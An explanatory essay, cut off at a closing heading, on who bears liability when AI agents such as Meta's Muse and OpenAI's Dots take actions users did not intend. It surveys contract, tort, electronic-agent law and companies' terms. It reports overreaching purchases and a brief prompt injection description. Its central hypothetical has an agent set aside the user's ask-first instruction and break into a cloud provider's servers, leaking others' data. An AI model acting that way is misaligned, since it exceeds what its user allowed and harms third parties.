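# Protecting users from AI agent actions they did not intend

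## AI agents, the companies behind them and the people who use them

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions, such as sending a message, buying a ticket or deleting a file, to reach a goal a person has set. A chatbot only produces text, and a person then decides what to do with it. *Before AI Agents Act, We Need Answers* (Joshi, 2025) gives the example of a trip, for which a chatbot suggests routes, whereas an agent finds the cheapest flight, buys the ticket, fills in the passport details and emails the boarding pass.

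A chatbot's wrong answer does damage only once someone relies on it, but an agent may have already sent an email or charged a card by the time anyone notices a mistake. An agent's action is unintended if the user neither asked for it nor would have approved it, whatever caused it. Lawyers, regulators and companies disagree about what companies owe users before such an action occurs, which safeguards are worth having, and who should bear the loss.

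Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that browses, shops and sends email, on 8 September 2026. Six weeks later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up, a figure also reported in CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that a quarter of them use it daily, mostly for shopping, and that the average purchase is over $200. The number of people who set up an agent can overstate how many use it. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data from a few weeks after the launch, according to which just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week and just over 4 million used it in any way.

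OpenAI's rival product, Dots, launched in September to a much smaller audience. A personal account needed a plan starting at $100 a month, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to its cheaper tier, which costs $20 a month according to Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*. The change applies worldwide, and OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* reports that Dots now also work in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users across the company's products, which shows how large the audience for Dots could become but not how many people have one.

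### From one request to many actions

An AI agent is built around a large language model, a program that a company has trained on large amounts of text and that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot act on its own. The agent's other parts matter a good deal in deciding who is to blame, and lawyers have given one of the fuller accounts of them. In spring 2026 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government body, convened more than 20 members of the country's legal community, including staff of OpenAI, Meta and Google, to discuss who is responsible for agents. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), the group's discussion paper, divides an agent into the model, which plans, and tools, which carry out the steps. The tools are usually ordinary code, and a step might be a web search, a database query or a request to another company's service.

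When a user asks an agent to book a restaurant table for four on Saturday, the agent's software sends the model the request, the standing instructions of the company that built the agent, and a list of available tools. The model returns a tool call, such as a search for nearby restaurants. The tool runs, the software adds the result to the text so far, and the model produces the next call, such as opening a booking page. If the restaurant is full, the model picks another. This repeats until the model reports that the task is done or the software pauses for a confirmation, in which the agent describes an action and waits for the user's approval. Some agents operate a computer screen in the same way. The model receives a screenshot and returns an action, such as a click at certain coordinates. A separate program performs the click, and the model receives a new screenshot.

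The user has written one sentence, and the model has selected everything after it. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, compares traditional software to a vending machine, which always dispenses the drink its programmer assigned to the button. By contrast, a spam filter that has learned from examples follows rules that no programmer wrote. Herbosch uses "autonomy" in a legal sense to mean that developers and the companies using a system do not wholly determine in advance what it does, without implying that it has a will or a mind. An autonomous agent may therefore try an approach that nobody had considered when its first one fails, which accounts for much of its usefulness and much of its risk.

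An agent's reach depends on its permissions, the access and authority that a user gives it in advance. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a typical set. Users choose which apps to connect and whether Muse may only read email or also send it. Muse can use stored passwords that are not visible to it, and it pays with a one-time card number from the payments company Stripe. Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026) reports that Dots can sign in to websites with passwords from a password manager and complete purchases once the user approves. Both products keep working after the user closes the app, so an agent can use a login it was given in September for a task in December that the user never had in mind.

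In Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, a second program called Sentinel allows each proposed action, blocks it or refers it to the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Lower-risk tasks that the user has authorised before go ahead without a question. A limit in ordinary code, such as a spending cap on a card, holds whatever the model produces, but the model may not follow a limit that the user types into the request, such as "ask me first", because it is just more text for the model to process.

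### Who can see and change what

A single agent usually involves several companies. The developer trains the model. A tool provider supplies something the agent uses, such as a payment service or a program that operates a web browser. The operator builds or configures the agent and offers it to people. IMDA splits this role into "system providers", who build agents, and "deployers", businesses that use agents for their own purposes. The end user is the person the agent acts for. Third parties are everyone else the agent's actions affect, such as a shop that receives an order or a stranger whose data leaks. The table summarizes the group's account of what each party controls.

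| Party | Can change | Cannot see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data and process, safety tests, built-in limits on the model, the uses it permits | How people phrase their requests, how others retrain the model, what the agent is finally used for |
| Tool provider | The tool's code and security, who may call it and how often | When the model will call the tool, and in what context |
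| Operator | Standing instructions, choice of tools, order of steps, approval points, activity records | The model's underlying behaviour, how far the user will rely on the agent |
| End user | The goal, the permissions, extra limits in the request, the answer to a confirmation | Design flaws in the agent, outages in other companies' tools |
| Third party | Very little beyond objecting or seeking a remedy afterwards | Nearly every decision by the other parties |

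The parties at the top of this table have the most control over the agent's basic behaviour, while those near the bottom know the most about the particular task. For example, the developer could make the model less inclined to take drastic steps but doesn't know that a certain user wants a yoga class, while the user knows this but cannot change the model. Much of the later argument over responsibility is about whether control or knowledge should count for more.

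The roles also overlap. Meta is both developer and operator, because it trains Muse Spark, the model that runs Muse, and offers Muse to the public. Stripe is a tool provider for Muse. A small company that rents a model from a large one is only an operator, and it depends on what the developer chooses to disclose about how the model behaves. The developer can cut off a customer who reaches the model through the developer's servers, but it loses that power if it has published the model for anyone to download.

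### Where unintended actions come from

The simplest source of unintended actions is a misread request, as when a user asks for a flight "next Friday" and the agent books the wrong Friday. The language models inside agents also invent facts and reason unreliably in chatbots, as Joshi points out, so these faults were likely to persist once the models could act.

In overreach, the agent understands the user's goal but goes further towards it than the user allowed. Joshi recounts that someone asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent (unrelated to operators as a class of company), to find the cheapest eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for $31 in total. From the outside, overreach can be hard to distinguish from misreading, and the egg purchase could be either. The two call for different remedies, because a more careful instruction may prevent a misreading but may do nothing about an agent that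 has registered the instruction and acts against it anyway.

In a prompt injection attack, an outsider plants text in a web page, email or file, and the agent mistakes it for instructions from its user. The design of the agent loop makes this possible because the user's request and the contents of a web page both reach the model as text. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* treated this danger separately from the model's own hard-to-reverse mistakes, and it remains a problem. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* concedes that the model, like many competing models, is susceptible to such attacks when it works as an agent.

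The operator's commercial interest is another possible source of unintended actions, and the one users would be least likely to notice. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, and Osmonbekov observes that handing shopping over to Muse gives Meta more influence over which sellers people find. Osmonbekov documents an incentive but no case of a biased purchase. Somebody who asks for a kettle and gets one has no obvious complaint, even if a seller who paid no fee offered a better one at a lower price. Whether the purchase was unintended depends on what the user would have approved had they known this.

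Finally, a tool may fail even when the model chooses sensibly. The Singapore group lists service errors, outages, and tools with wider access than their task requires. If a payment service charges a card and then returns an error message, an agent could pay twice even though nothing in the model's plan looks wrong. These sources can also combine. For example, an outage in one company's tool may lead another company's model to overreach.

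### Four ways of not knowing

Users can be unaware of different things, and giving them more information helps much more with some of these gaps than with others.

A person may not know that an agent is present. Herbosch contrasts a driver who chooses a self-driving car with a patient whose hospital uses AI without the patient's knowledge. Employees could be in a similar position to the patient, because OpenAI enables Dots by default on its plan for large organisations, where employees did not choose the product. IMDA also expects people to interact with agents less through chat windows and more through background software, which would make agents easier to overlook.

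Other users know they have an agent but don't know what it is allowed to do. Axios notes that Muse's permissions can be limited to a single task, transaction or period of time, which helps users who study the settings. However, Meta advertises Muse as needing "no technical experience", and the people this attracts presumably don't study the settings.

The third gap concerns how often agents fail. Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* quotes Meta's warning that Muse "can and will still make mistakes", along with its expectation that its safety systems will make them rarer and less damaging. The warning is candid but includes no error rate, so users can't tell from it whether to expect one in ten errands to go wrong or one in ten thousand, which would justify very different permissions.

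Last, a user may understand all of this and still not know about a particular action, because the agent may take it while the user is asleep or during a task that needs no approval. Muse keeps a full record of what it has done and plans to do, so the user can find out, though perhaps too late. Asking for confirmation does not always inform the user either. Meta's executives told Axios that people who face too many requests begin to approve them by reflex, and a user who clicks "yes" without reading knows little more about the action than one who was never asked.

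### Alice and the midnight class

The Singapore group based its discussion on a hypothetical case. A company, Y, offers the public a personal assistant agent that operates a computer. Y did not train the underlying model. Y's terms of use allow everyday tasks such as booking restaurants and forbid illegal ones. They also state that the agent may sometimes take unexpected actions and that users remain responsible for what it does.

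Alice uses the agent for daily chores. She gives it a secure link to a document, hosted by cloud provider Z, with her name, phone number and credit card details. The card has a payment limit. Each time she sets a new task, she tells the agent to ask her before it does anything sensitive or high-impact, unless she has explicitly told it otherwise. This includes making purchases or accessing sensitive data without her prior authorisation.

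She asks it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. At midnight, Z's service is unexpectedly down for maintenance, and the agent cannot open the document. The agent breaks into Z's servers to get the data, although Z has taken the security measures usual in its industry. The break-in causes Z further downtime and financial loss. It also exposes other customers' documents, and identity thieves later steal money from some of the people whose details leaked.

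Before the break-in, the model produced a chain of thought, the written reasoning that many current models generate before they act. It described the step as high-impact, the kind on which the model would normally consult Alice, but Alice was asleep and the class might soon be full. IMDA cautions that such text does not always accurately show how a model reached its output. Z and the people whose data leaked now want compensation.

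### The legal routes to compensation

None of them can sue the agent, because courts hold only persons to account. In law, a person is either a human being or an entity, such as a company, to which the law gives rights and duties. An AI agent is neither, and it has no money to pay with. Some scholars would grant AI systems legal personhood, and Herbosch cites a 2021 proposal to do so. The Singapore group agreed that agents are not legal persons and cannot meaningfully be accountable for harm. Every claim therefore has to be made against a human being or a company behind the software, and the law offers a handful of ways to do this.

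Contract law enforces what the parties agreed, including who bears which risk. Y's terms are a contract, and the sentence that leaves Alice responsible is a disclaimer, which is a term that frees a company from responsibility for a stated risk. Joshi finds that most agent developers similarly supply their products "as-is". Some countries, including Singapore, limit such terms by statute. A contract usually binds and protects only the people who made it, so the people whose details leaked from Z cannot rely on promises between Alice and Y.

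Anyone who is not a party to the contract must rely on tort, the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract. The most common tort is negligence. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care (a duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm), breached that duty, and thereby caused a loss of a kind that was reasonably foreseeable. How far Y, the developer or Alice could be liable for negligence falls under the view that each company is responsible for what it controls.

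Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to prove that anyone was careless. In the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water burst from a reservoir and flooded a neighbouring mine, and the reservoir's owner had to pay regardless of fault. Some members of the Singapore group thought the escaping water was a useful parallel to an agent's unexpected behaviour, while others doubted that an agent is a "dangerous thing" in the same sense. Product liability, a more familiar form of strict liability, makes companies pay for damage from defective goods. Singapore's product liability rules do not cover losses from AI, but the European Union's revised directive covers defective AI systems that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026.

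The word "agent" has a different meaning in the law of agency. There, an agent is a person, such as an estate agent or a broker, who deals with others on behalf of a principal. The agent's acts bind the principal if they are within the agent's authority, and the agent must be loyal to the principal. Software cannot be an agent in this sense because it is not a person. A court might still borrow the rules of agency, for instance by holding whoever authorised the software responsible for its acts. The Singapore group considered this possibility briefly, then focused on contract and tort.

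Opinions differ on whether these routes are enough. Herbosch argues that AI agents are similar enough to traditional products for existing tort law to handle them with specific changes, and criticizes other scholars for assuming that a new technology must need new law. Most of the Singapore group also thought contract and negligence law could handle many cases. They were less confident that this would work for consumers, who would have to find out which part of an opaque system failed and pay for the expertise to prove it. They also left open who should pay when an agent causes harm even though every party took reasonable care.

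## The view that users answer for their agents

If an agent causes a loss even though every company behind it took reasonable care, the user who gave the agent its task could be the one to bear that loss. Large AI companies already make users responsible in their terms of use, and laws from the early days of automated trading suggest a similar rule.

### Choice, benefit and care

Consumers choose whether to use an AI agent. Herbosch argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that those who do presumably expect to gain from it, and that the risk depends partly on how heavily they choose to rely on it. Users also often know things that nobody else does. For example, when someone asks an agent to answer an invitation, neither the developer nor the host can tell whether that person wants to go.

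Bearing the loss gives the user a reason to be careful. Someone who has to pay for an agent's bad purchases will probably give it a card with a $50 limit instead of a $5,000 one. Checking every step would prevent nearly all harm, but as Herbosch points out, it would also remove most of the reason for having an agent. The user is in a good position to decide how much to check. Some members of IMDA's group in Singapore feared that if companies had to pay, users would have less reason to act responsibly, a problem economists call moral hazard. Members also suggested that agents are now so well known to be unpredictable that everyone who builds or uses one might count as having accepted the risk.

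Other people also need to rely on what an agent does. A shop that receives an order cannot see the conversation that led to it. If users could cancel whenever their agents had misunderstood them, shops would have to check each order with a human or turn agents away, and users would lose much of what they wanted from an agent.

The argument from care holds only to the extent that users can change the outcome. In its written reasoning before the break-in, Alice's agent mentioned her instruction to ask first and set it aside. The Singapore group observed that if this reasoning is accurate, a better instruction would probably have made no difference. Making Alice pay might persuade her to use the agent less, but there is no obvious precaution it would teach her to take. The argument from benefit is also limited, because companies gain too, as Meta would from its planned fee on sales made through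 Muse.

### Software that binds the person using it

American law had rules for software that makes contracts long before language models existed. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts an action or responds to messages without a person reviewing what it does. The official comments treat such a program as a tool, and the person who uses a tool is generally responsible for the results.

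Section 9 attributes an electronic record, such as an order, to a person if it was "the act of the person", and the comments include the acts of that person's electronic agent. Their example is a computer that a business has programmed to order goods when stock reaches a certain level. Section 14 adds that two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew about it or saw the terms. A buyer therefore cannot avoid the contract just by showing that no human intended that purchase. In the drafters' view, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine.

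Section 10 gives a limited right to undo mistakes. Suppose a shopper dealing with a seller's automated system types 1,000 instead of 100. The shopper can cancel the order if the system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The shopper must notify the seller promptly after learning of the error, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. No contract can remove this right, but a seller can keep it from arising by showing a confirmation screen before accepting the order.

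This right does little for someone whose AI agent makes the mistake, because it covers only human errors. Under the comments, an electronic agent's own mistake is a "system error", and the general law of mistake governs it unless the parties had agreed on a procedure for catching errors. Someone who mistakenly types an order for 1,000 items may therefore have a statutory way out, while someone whose agent typed the same number would not.

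### Thirteen trades in one night

The general law of mistake can offer little relief when computers deal with each other, as the Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) shows. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed most of the standing offers on it. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to its own pricing program, so the program stopped generating new orders and few offers remained on the exchange. B2C2, a trading firm, used software that relied on market prices. When the software found too few, it used a price its programmer had set in advance of 10 Bitcoin for one unit of Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, although the market rate was about 0.04 Bitcoin.

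Meanwhile, Quoine's system calculated that two customers who had borrowed Ethereum might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought some for them at the best price on offer. In 13 trades they paid about 3,093 Bitcoin for about 309 Ethereum, roughly 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Quoine relied mainly on the doctrine of unilateral mistake, which can release a party from a contract made under a fundamental mistake if the other party knew of it. A court can also step in if the other party only ought to have known but behaved unconscionably. No human on either side knew about the trades as they happened, so four of the five judges looked at the programmer's state of mind, from the writing of the program until the contract was formed. They asked whether B2C2's programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken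 party would accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. They accepted the trial judge's finding that he had set the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect his firm against unexpected events. The customers had also been mistaken about how the exchange would behave, not about the terms of the trades, and the court upheld the contracts.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought this gave machines too much authority. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote. He would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew what had happened would have had to see it as a gross error. B2C2's programmer had seen it that way the morning after the trades, when he sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Since the parties could reverse the trades without harming anyone else, Mance would have let Quoine do so.

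If an agent paid a shop $10,000 for a $40 kettle, which is the same multiple, the majority's test would help the buyer only if whoever programmed the shop's price had meant to exploit customers' mistakes. Mance's test would probably release the buyer. Neither test would help much with most unintended purchases, because they look normal to the seller. A reasonable grocer, for instance, might not have recognized the $31 egg order as a mistake.

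### When nobody wrote the choice

The majority in *Quoine* relied on both programs being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. The judges could therefore trace a trade back to the programmer who had provided for it. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further, particularly for a computer that could "be said to have a mind of its own".

This method works poorly for AI agents. Nobody wrote a rule directing Alice's agent to break into a server, so a court would have no programmer's purpose to examine. Members of IMDA's group saw a risk that, if the analysis stopped there, the companies controlling an agent could use its unpredictability as an excuse. Mance's approach does not require a programmer, but the group noted that it would make contracts less certain, because the outcome would depend on what a court found commercially reasonable.

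The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* allows for the possibility that software might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and leaves courts free to read its definition of an electronic agent accordingly. Its comments attribute an order to "the person operating or programing the machine", without distinguishing between the two. In their example of a business that reorders stock, the same firm does both. In a consumer product like Muse, Meta does the programming and the user does the operating, and the comments give no way to decide which of them an order should be attributed to.

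Courts could instead borrow from the law of agency. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects American courts to ask what authority a user gave, either openly through settings and instructions or by repeatedly letting the software do the same kind of task. A user who knowingly keeps the benefit of an unauthorised purchase may also count as having approved it. In the firm's view, it remains unsettled when a consumer's AI agent can bind the consumer at all. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule applies to both users and companies, but does not determine which of them should pay.

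A shop needs to rely on orders just as much when a language model places them as when a fixed program does, so this part of the case for user responsibility still holds. But it shows only that the user should pay the shop, not that the user should be unable to recover the money from the company that supplied the agent. Electronic-agent law also covers only transactions between people or organisations, so it does not help someone whose agent deletes the family photographs, or the victims of a break-in.

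### What users agree to

Companies have filled many of the gaps in the law by contract. A section on Dots in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) makes users "responsible for actions [the agents] take and content they share on your behalf". ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates the section to 30 September 2026. Users are also responsible for transactions and must provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes reviewing the agent's actions and communications. If a payment goes wrong, they must promptly raise it with their bank or payment provider, whose rules then matter a great deal.

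Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes consumers responsible for whatever they submit "and all Actions", its term for what the software does on their behalf. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic also warns in its terms that actions may not "be error free or operate as you intended". Under these clauses, users are responsible even for actions that Anthropic concedes they may not have intended.

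Google's terms have a similar effect but use more general language. According to Loyal Agents' *Express disclaimer*, a comparison of consumer terms as they stood in April 2026, Google supplies Gemini "as-is" and caps its liability at $200 or twelve months of fees, whichever is greater. The comparison also covered Claude, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. The terms for all four products shifted risk to the user, and paying for a subscription did not materially change this.

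Meta has taken the same position with Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that it acquired. *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* reports that users are solely responsible for what their agents do and fail to do. However, Meta advertises no-fee returns and a return guarantee on eligible purchases for Muse shoppers who pay through Link, Stripe's payment service. These could undo some unwanted orders without anyone having to establish fault.

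OpenAI's terms stand out because they require the user to supervise the agent as well as to pay. A company could use such a clause to argue that a user who did not review the agent's emails was at fault. The duty is hard to reconcile with a product that keeps working after the user has closed the app.

### Responsibility that grows with understanding

*How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, defends a more selective version of user responsibility. The developer can usually prevent harm most cheaply, since it chooses the training data and safeguards and can spread their cost through its prices. But if a doctor uses a diagnostic tool knowing its error rate, or someone replaces a lawyer with ChatGPT despite explicit warnings, Herbosch thinks it makes little sense to blame the developer alone. Holding developers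 responsible for everything could also keep useful but imperfect tools off the market. Herbosch concludes that users' accountability "should scale with their capacity to make informed deployment decisions".

The longer article suggests that courts could reduce the company's liability in proportion to the user's share of responsibility. Courts would expect more care from users as companies gave them better information. If an agent caused a $1,000 loss, a user who ignored a clear and specific warning might bear 60% of the fault and recover $400, while one who had no realistic way of knowing about the danger might recover the full amount.

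Most consumers would probably be near the bottom of this scale. The doctor in Herbosch's example knows how often the tool is wrong, whereas Muse users have only Meta's general warning. How much ordinary users understand is partly an empirical question, but they cannot weigh a risk that nobody has described to them. Herbosch also accepts that shifting responsibility away from the developer makes no sense when a system is too complex for users to understand, and gives self-driving cars as the example. A general-purpose agent with access to someone's email, files and bank card may well belong in the same category. Even then, a user who reads and approves a confirmation for a $900 television has made an informed choice about that purchase, and there seems to be little reason for anyone else to pay for it.

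Applying the scale to each user would be expensive because a court would have to find out what that person understood, possibly in a dispute over a $31 grocery order. Some in the Singapore group thought that sorting users by sophistication could become unwieldy. For agents marketed to the general public, they proposed asking what a "reasonable non-technical user" would have done. Alice's repeated instruction to ask first looks reasonable by that standard. The group questioned how far the law could also expect her to monitor the agent continuously, since it might do something unexpected at any moment.

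The scale would also reward companies for issuing warnings, because a better-informed user bears more of the loss. American product liability law already includes a duty to warn, and a specific warning that an agent often misreads dates, for example, would help people protect themselves. A general warning that agents may act unexpectedly gives them almost nothing to act on. If it still counted as information, companies could shift the loss to users without helping them avoid it.

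### How far a disclaimer can go

Members of IMDA's group worried that the developer can disclaim responsibility to the operator, who can do the same to the user, leaving the user with nobody to pass the risk to. Consumers cannot negotiate the terms and may be the least able to judge the danger. The group asked whether disclaimers should have a limit, so that a company could not avoid responsibility for a bad outcome just by warning that it was possible. Besides limiting the sum a company pays, a disclaimer may help persuade a court in a negligence case that the company owed only a narrow duty of care, or none.

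Several rules limit what companies can achieve this way. A term binds users only if it is part of the contract. In *Quoine*, the exchange had posted a risk statement on its website reserving the right to cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", which described the disputed trades. The Singapore Court of Appeal held that the clause did not bind users because Quoine had not given them sufficient notice of it. The same reasoning could defeat a disclaimer that an agent company adds to a web page without telling its users.

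A term that forms part of the contract may still be unenforceable because it is unfair. The Singapore group pointed to two statutes. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and can exclude liability for other losses from negligence only if the term is reasonable. The Consumer Protection (Fair Trading) Act 2003 lets consumers sue over unfair practices, including misleading claims. This could matter if a company advertised an agent as reliable but disclaimed responsibility for its mistakes in the small print, a combination the group said developers should avoid. American courts can refuse to enforce grossly one-sided terms under the doctrine of unconscionability, and the comments to the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* preserve that power over standard-form contracts. Some companies also adapt their terms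 to the country, as Anthropic has done with separate terms for consumers in the United Kingdom.

Frankfurt Kurnit says courts may be especially sceptical of a company that disclaims responsibility for software it designed or controls. The firm cites a Canadian tribunal that held an airline liable for its chatbot's false statements about bereavement fares and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The chatbot represented the company, not a customer, so the case only indirectly supports the view that users answer for their agents.

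Striking out a disclaimer does not by itself make a company liable. Even if Alice persuaded a court that the disclaimer used by Y, the company that offered her the agent, was unreasonable, she would still have to prove that Y had done something wrong.

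## The view that each company answers for what it controls

Under this view, a party's responsibility for an unintended action should match its power to prevent that action, so whether Y did something wrong depends on what it could have done differently. The developer shapes the model's behaviour without seeing each use, while the operator chooses the tools, default permissions, approval points and audience. Y, for example, decided to offer the general public an agent that could operate a web browser.

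### The cheesecake and the plane ticket

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, written by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues for OpenAI, set out an early version of this view in December 2023, more than a year before the company released its Operator agent. In its example, a user outside Japan asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the agent's operator could have required explicit approval for purchases, and the user could have declined to give spending power to software that was not fully reliable. Even the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. Since each could have prevented the loss, each can blame the others.

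The OpenAI group proposed agreeing in advance on baseline practices for developers, operators and users. After an accident, people could ask who had departed from those practices in a way that let the harm happen. The group also wanted at least one person or company to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. These aims conflict when everyone has followed the baseline, because someone must still be held accountable. The group made no strong recommendation on how to structure accountability.

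OpenAI's scheme had three main roles, but more recent schemes have more. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition on AI security, lists at least seven, and a working document by IMDA's legal group in Singapore lists nine. The longer lists describe the industry more accurately, but they also show how many companies a victim might have to investigate.

### Dividing blame by intent or by autonomy

Knowing who controls what does not settle how much each party should pay. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, proposes grading responsibility by intent. Every machine-learning system pursues an objective that a person chose, and Hilbert divides responsibility into five layers: the choice of objective, the training data, the product's design and audience, the request, and the duty to watch for harm after release. At each layer, a court would ask whether the conduct was the party's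 own, whether it caused a foreseeable harm, and what share of the blame the party deserves. The more specifically a party intended the harmful result, the larger its share.

Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. Someone who makes a die with only one face knows how it will land, while the maker of a fair six-sided die chooses the odds but not the roll. A model's developer similarly shapes the odds without choosing any particular output, and it should answer for the dangerous results that it knew or should have known were possible.

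Nobody intended the break-in at Z, and Alice had told her agent to ask first, so her share under this scheme would probably be small. The dispute would be about what the developer and Y should have known. Hilbert argues that the chain of human decisions behind an AI system's output never breaks, but this shows only that human choices led to the break-in. A court would still have to decide which of those choices, if any, was a bad one.

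*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), by the think tank Interface, assigns responsibility according to how independently the AI agent works. Interface borrows the idea from British law on self-driving cars, under which the person in the driving seat is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself. Insurers compensate crash victims promptly and can then recover the money from the party at fault. Interface proposes five levels of autonomy for AI agents. At levels 1 and 2, the agent performs narrow tasks under close supervision, and the user remains largely responsible. Responsibility starts to move towards the companies at levels 3 and 4, and they bear more of it at level 5, where the agent decides what to do with little human involvement.

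Interface would not release users from all responsibility, because that could create moral hazard. Users would still have to take care in choosing an agent and deciding what to use it for. Interface acknowledges that they would have less help with that choice than a car owner, because British law requires official authorisation for self-driving cars and no comparable system exists for agents.

It can also be hard to assign a product to one level. Muse asks the user before some actions but not others, so its level could change from one task to the next. Interface hopes the scale would encourage companies to add more approval points. That seems likely, but an operator might add some of them mainly to shift responsibility back to the user.

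The idea has some support in British industry. MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reports that firms want rules that focus on outcomes and vary with an agent's autonomy. The regulators' paper has a five-level scale of autonomy, which runs from a "tool" to a largely theoretical "autonomous actor", according to the law firm Ashurst.

### What each party could have done for Alice

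The Singapore group disagreed about how much to expect of developers. Some members would limit developers' duties to general risks, such as invented facts, leaked data and vulnerability to malicious prompts, because a developer cannot anticipate everything people will do with its model. Operators, who know how the model will be used, would deal with the risks specific to that use. Other members replied that developers have the most control over the model, and should therefore build in strong protections and tell everyone else about the remaining dangers.

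The developer may also never have tested an agent's parts together, including its memory, tools and connections to other services. This is a good reason to expect the operator to run its own tests. The table summarizes the measures the group considered reasonable in Alice's case and the questions it left open.

| Party | Reasonable measures | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Train the model to follow instructions; build in limits against illegal or harmful acts; disclose weaknesses, such as gaps in how well it follows instructions or how often it asks for confirmation | How far must it anticipate particular uses? |
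| Tool provider | Supply a browser tool that works correctly, as this one did | Should the tool have blocked websites known to be harmful? |
| Operator (Y) | Test whether the agent follows instructions and avoids illegal or unsafe acts; add safeguards if it does badly; give users ways to oversee it; disclose remaining risks | Is a general warning about unexpected actions enough? |
| End user (Alice) | Tell the agent to ask before sensitive steps; monitor what it does | How much monitoring can anyone expect of her? |
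| Cloud provider (Z) | Maintain the security usual in its industry | Must it also guard against agents, for example with a test meant to keep software out? |

Alice's measures are the ones the group's "reasonable non-technical user" would take. Courts could still expect more from an expert, much as they distinguish between a director who runs a company and one who only sits on its board.

### The negligence claim, step by step

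Z and the people whose details leaked would first have to show that the party they sued owed them a duty of care. The group generally agreed that carelessness by any party in the chain could foreseeably harm them. However, Singapore law also requires proximity, meaning a sufficiently close and direct relationship. Y may never have dealt with Z, and a duty to everyone its agent might affect would be a duty to the whole world. But companies that release software at scale often have to keep repairing its security flaws. Some members also argued that control creates proximity, since a company that decides how and where an agent works ought to have in mind the people the agent could harm.

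The next step is breach. Alice took a sensible precaution and Z had the usual security, but the hypothetical does not specify how the developer trained the model or what tests Y ran. If Y had seen the agent ignore instructions in testing and released it anyway, the claimants would have a strong case. If the agent had passed demanding tests, their case would be much weaker. The group could not determine how much testing or how many safeguards would be enough, particularly for an agent meant to work out the details for itself.

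The claimants must then prove that the careless act caused their loss. Suppose Y had carelessly left out an approval step for purchases. The agent broke into Z's servers before it bought anything, so an approval step would not have prevented the break-in. The agent's written reasoning makes Alice's instructions an unlikely cause, but it does not show whether the fault lay in the model's training or in Y's design.

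To find out where the fault lay, claimants might need confidential code and training data, and experts to interpret them. Some members thought it nearly impossible to locate a fault in software that had learned from examples. Others pointed out that courts often deal with missing evidence and already have rules for dividing blame.

Last, the claimants can recover only for types of loss that were reasonably foreseeable. Exactly how the harm came about generally does not matter. The group's example is a company whose trading agent steals from other users' accounts. The company may not have foreseen the theft, but it could have foreseen that a trading agent might lose people money. For Alice's agent, a defendant could argue that a break-in was an abnormal escalation from a personal assistant's daily errands. The strength of that argument depends partly on how often agents exceed their instructions.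 Against the people whose details leaked, a defendant could also blame the identity thieves who took their money instead of the leak.

### When everyone has taken care

The group accepted that, given the limits of current safeguards, the break-in could have happened even if each party had taken reasonable care. Such incidents could be common without any company being careless. If an agent did something so drastic only once in ten million tasks, and people gave it ten million tasks a day, there would be about one such incident a day.

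In that case, a negligence claim fails and the loss stays with Z and the people whose details leaked, who had almost no control over the agent. This is a serious problem for a view that ties responsibility to control. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, gives one possible reply in *Data protection and privacy risks*. It accepts that companies do not fully control how an agent behaves, but says they still control whether it is released and how much risk they tolerate.

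The reply is partly right, since nobody forced Y to sell the agent. But if releasing an agent is enough to make a company responsible for whatever the agent does, the company's precautions no longer affect its responsibility, and the view becomes a form of strict liability. Anyone who wants to keep the view distinct from strict liability has to accept that some victims will receive no compensation.

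### Rules that start with the operator

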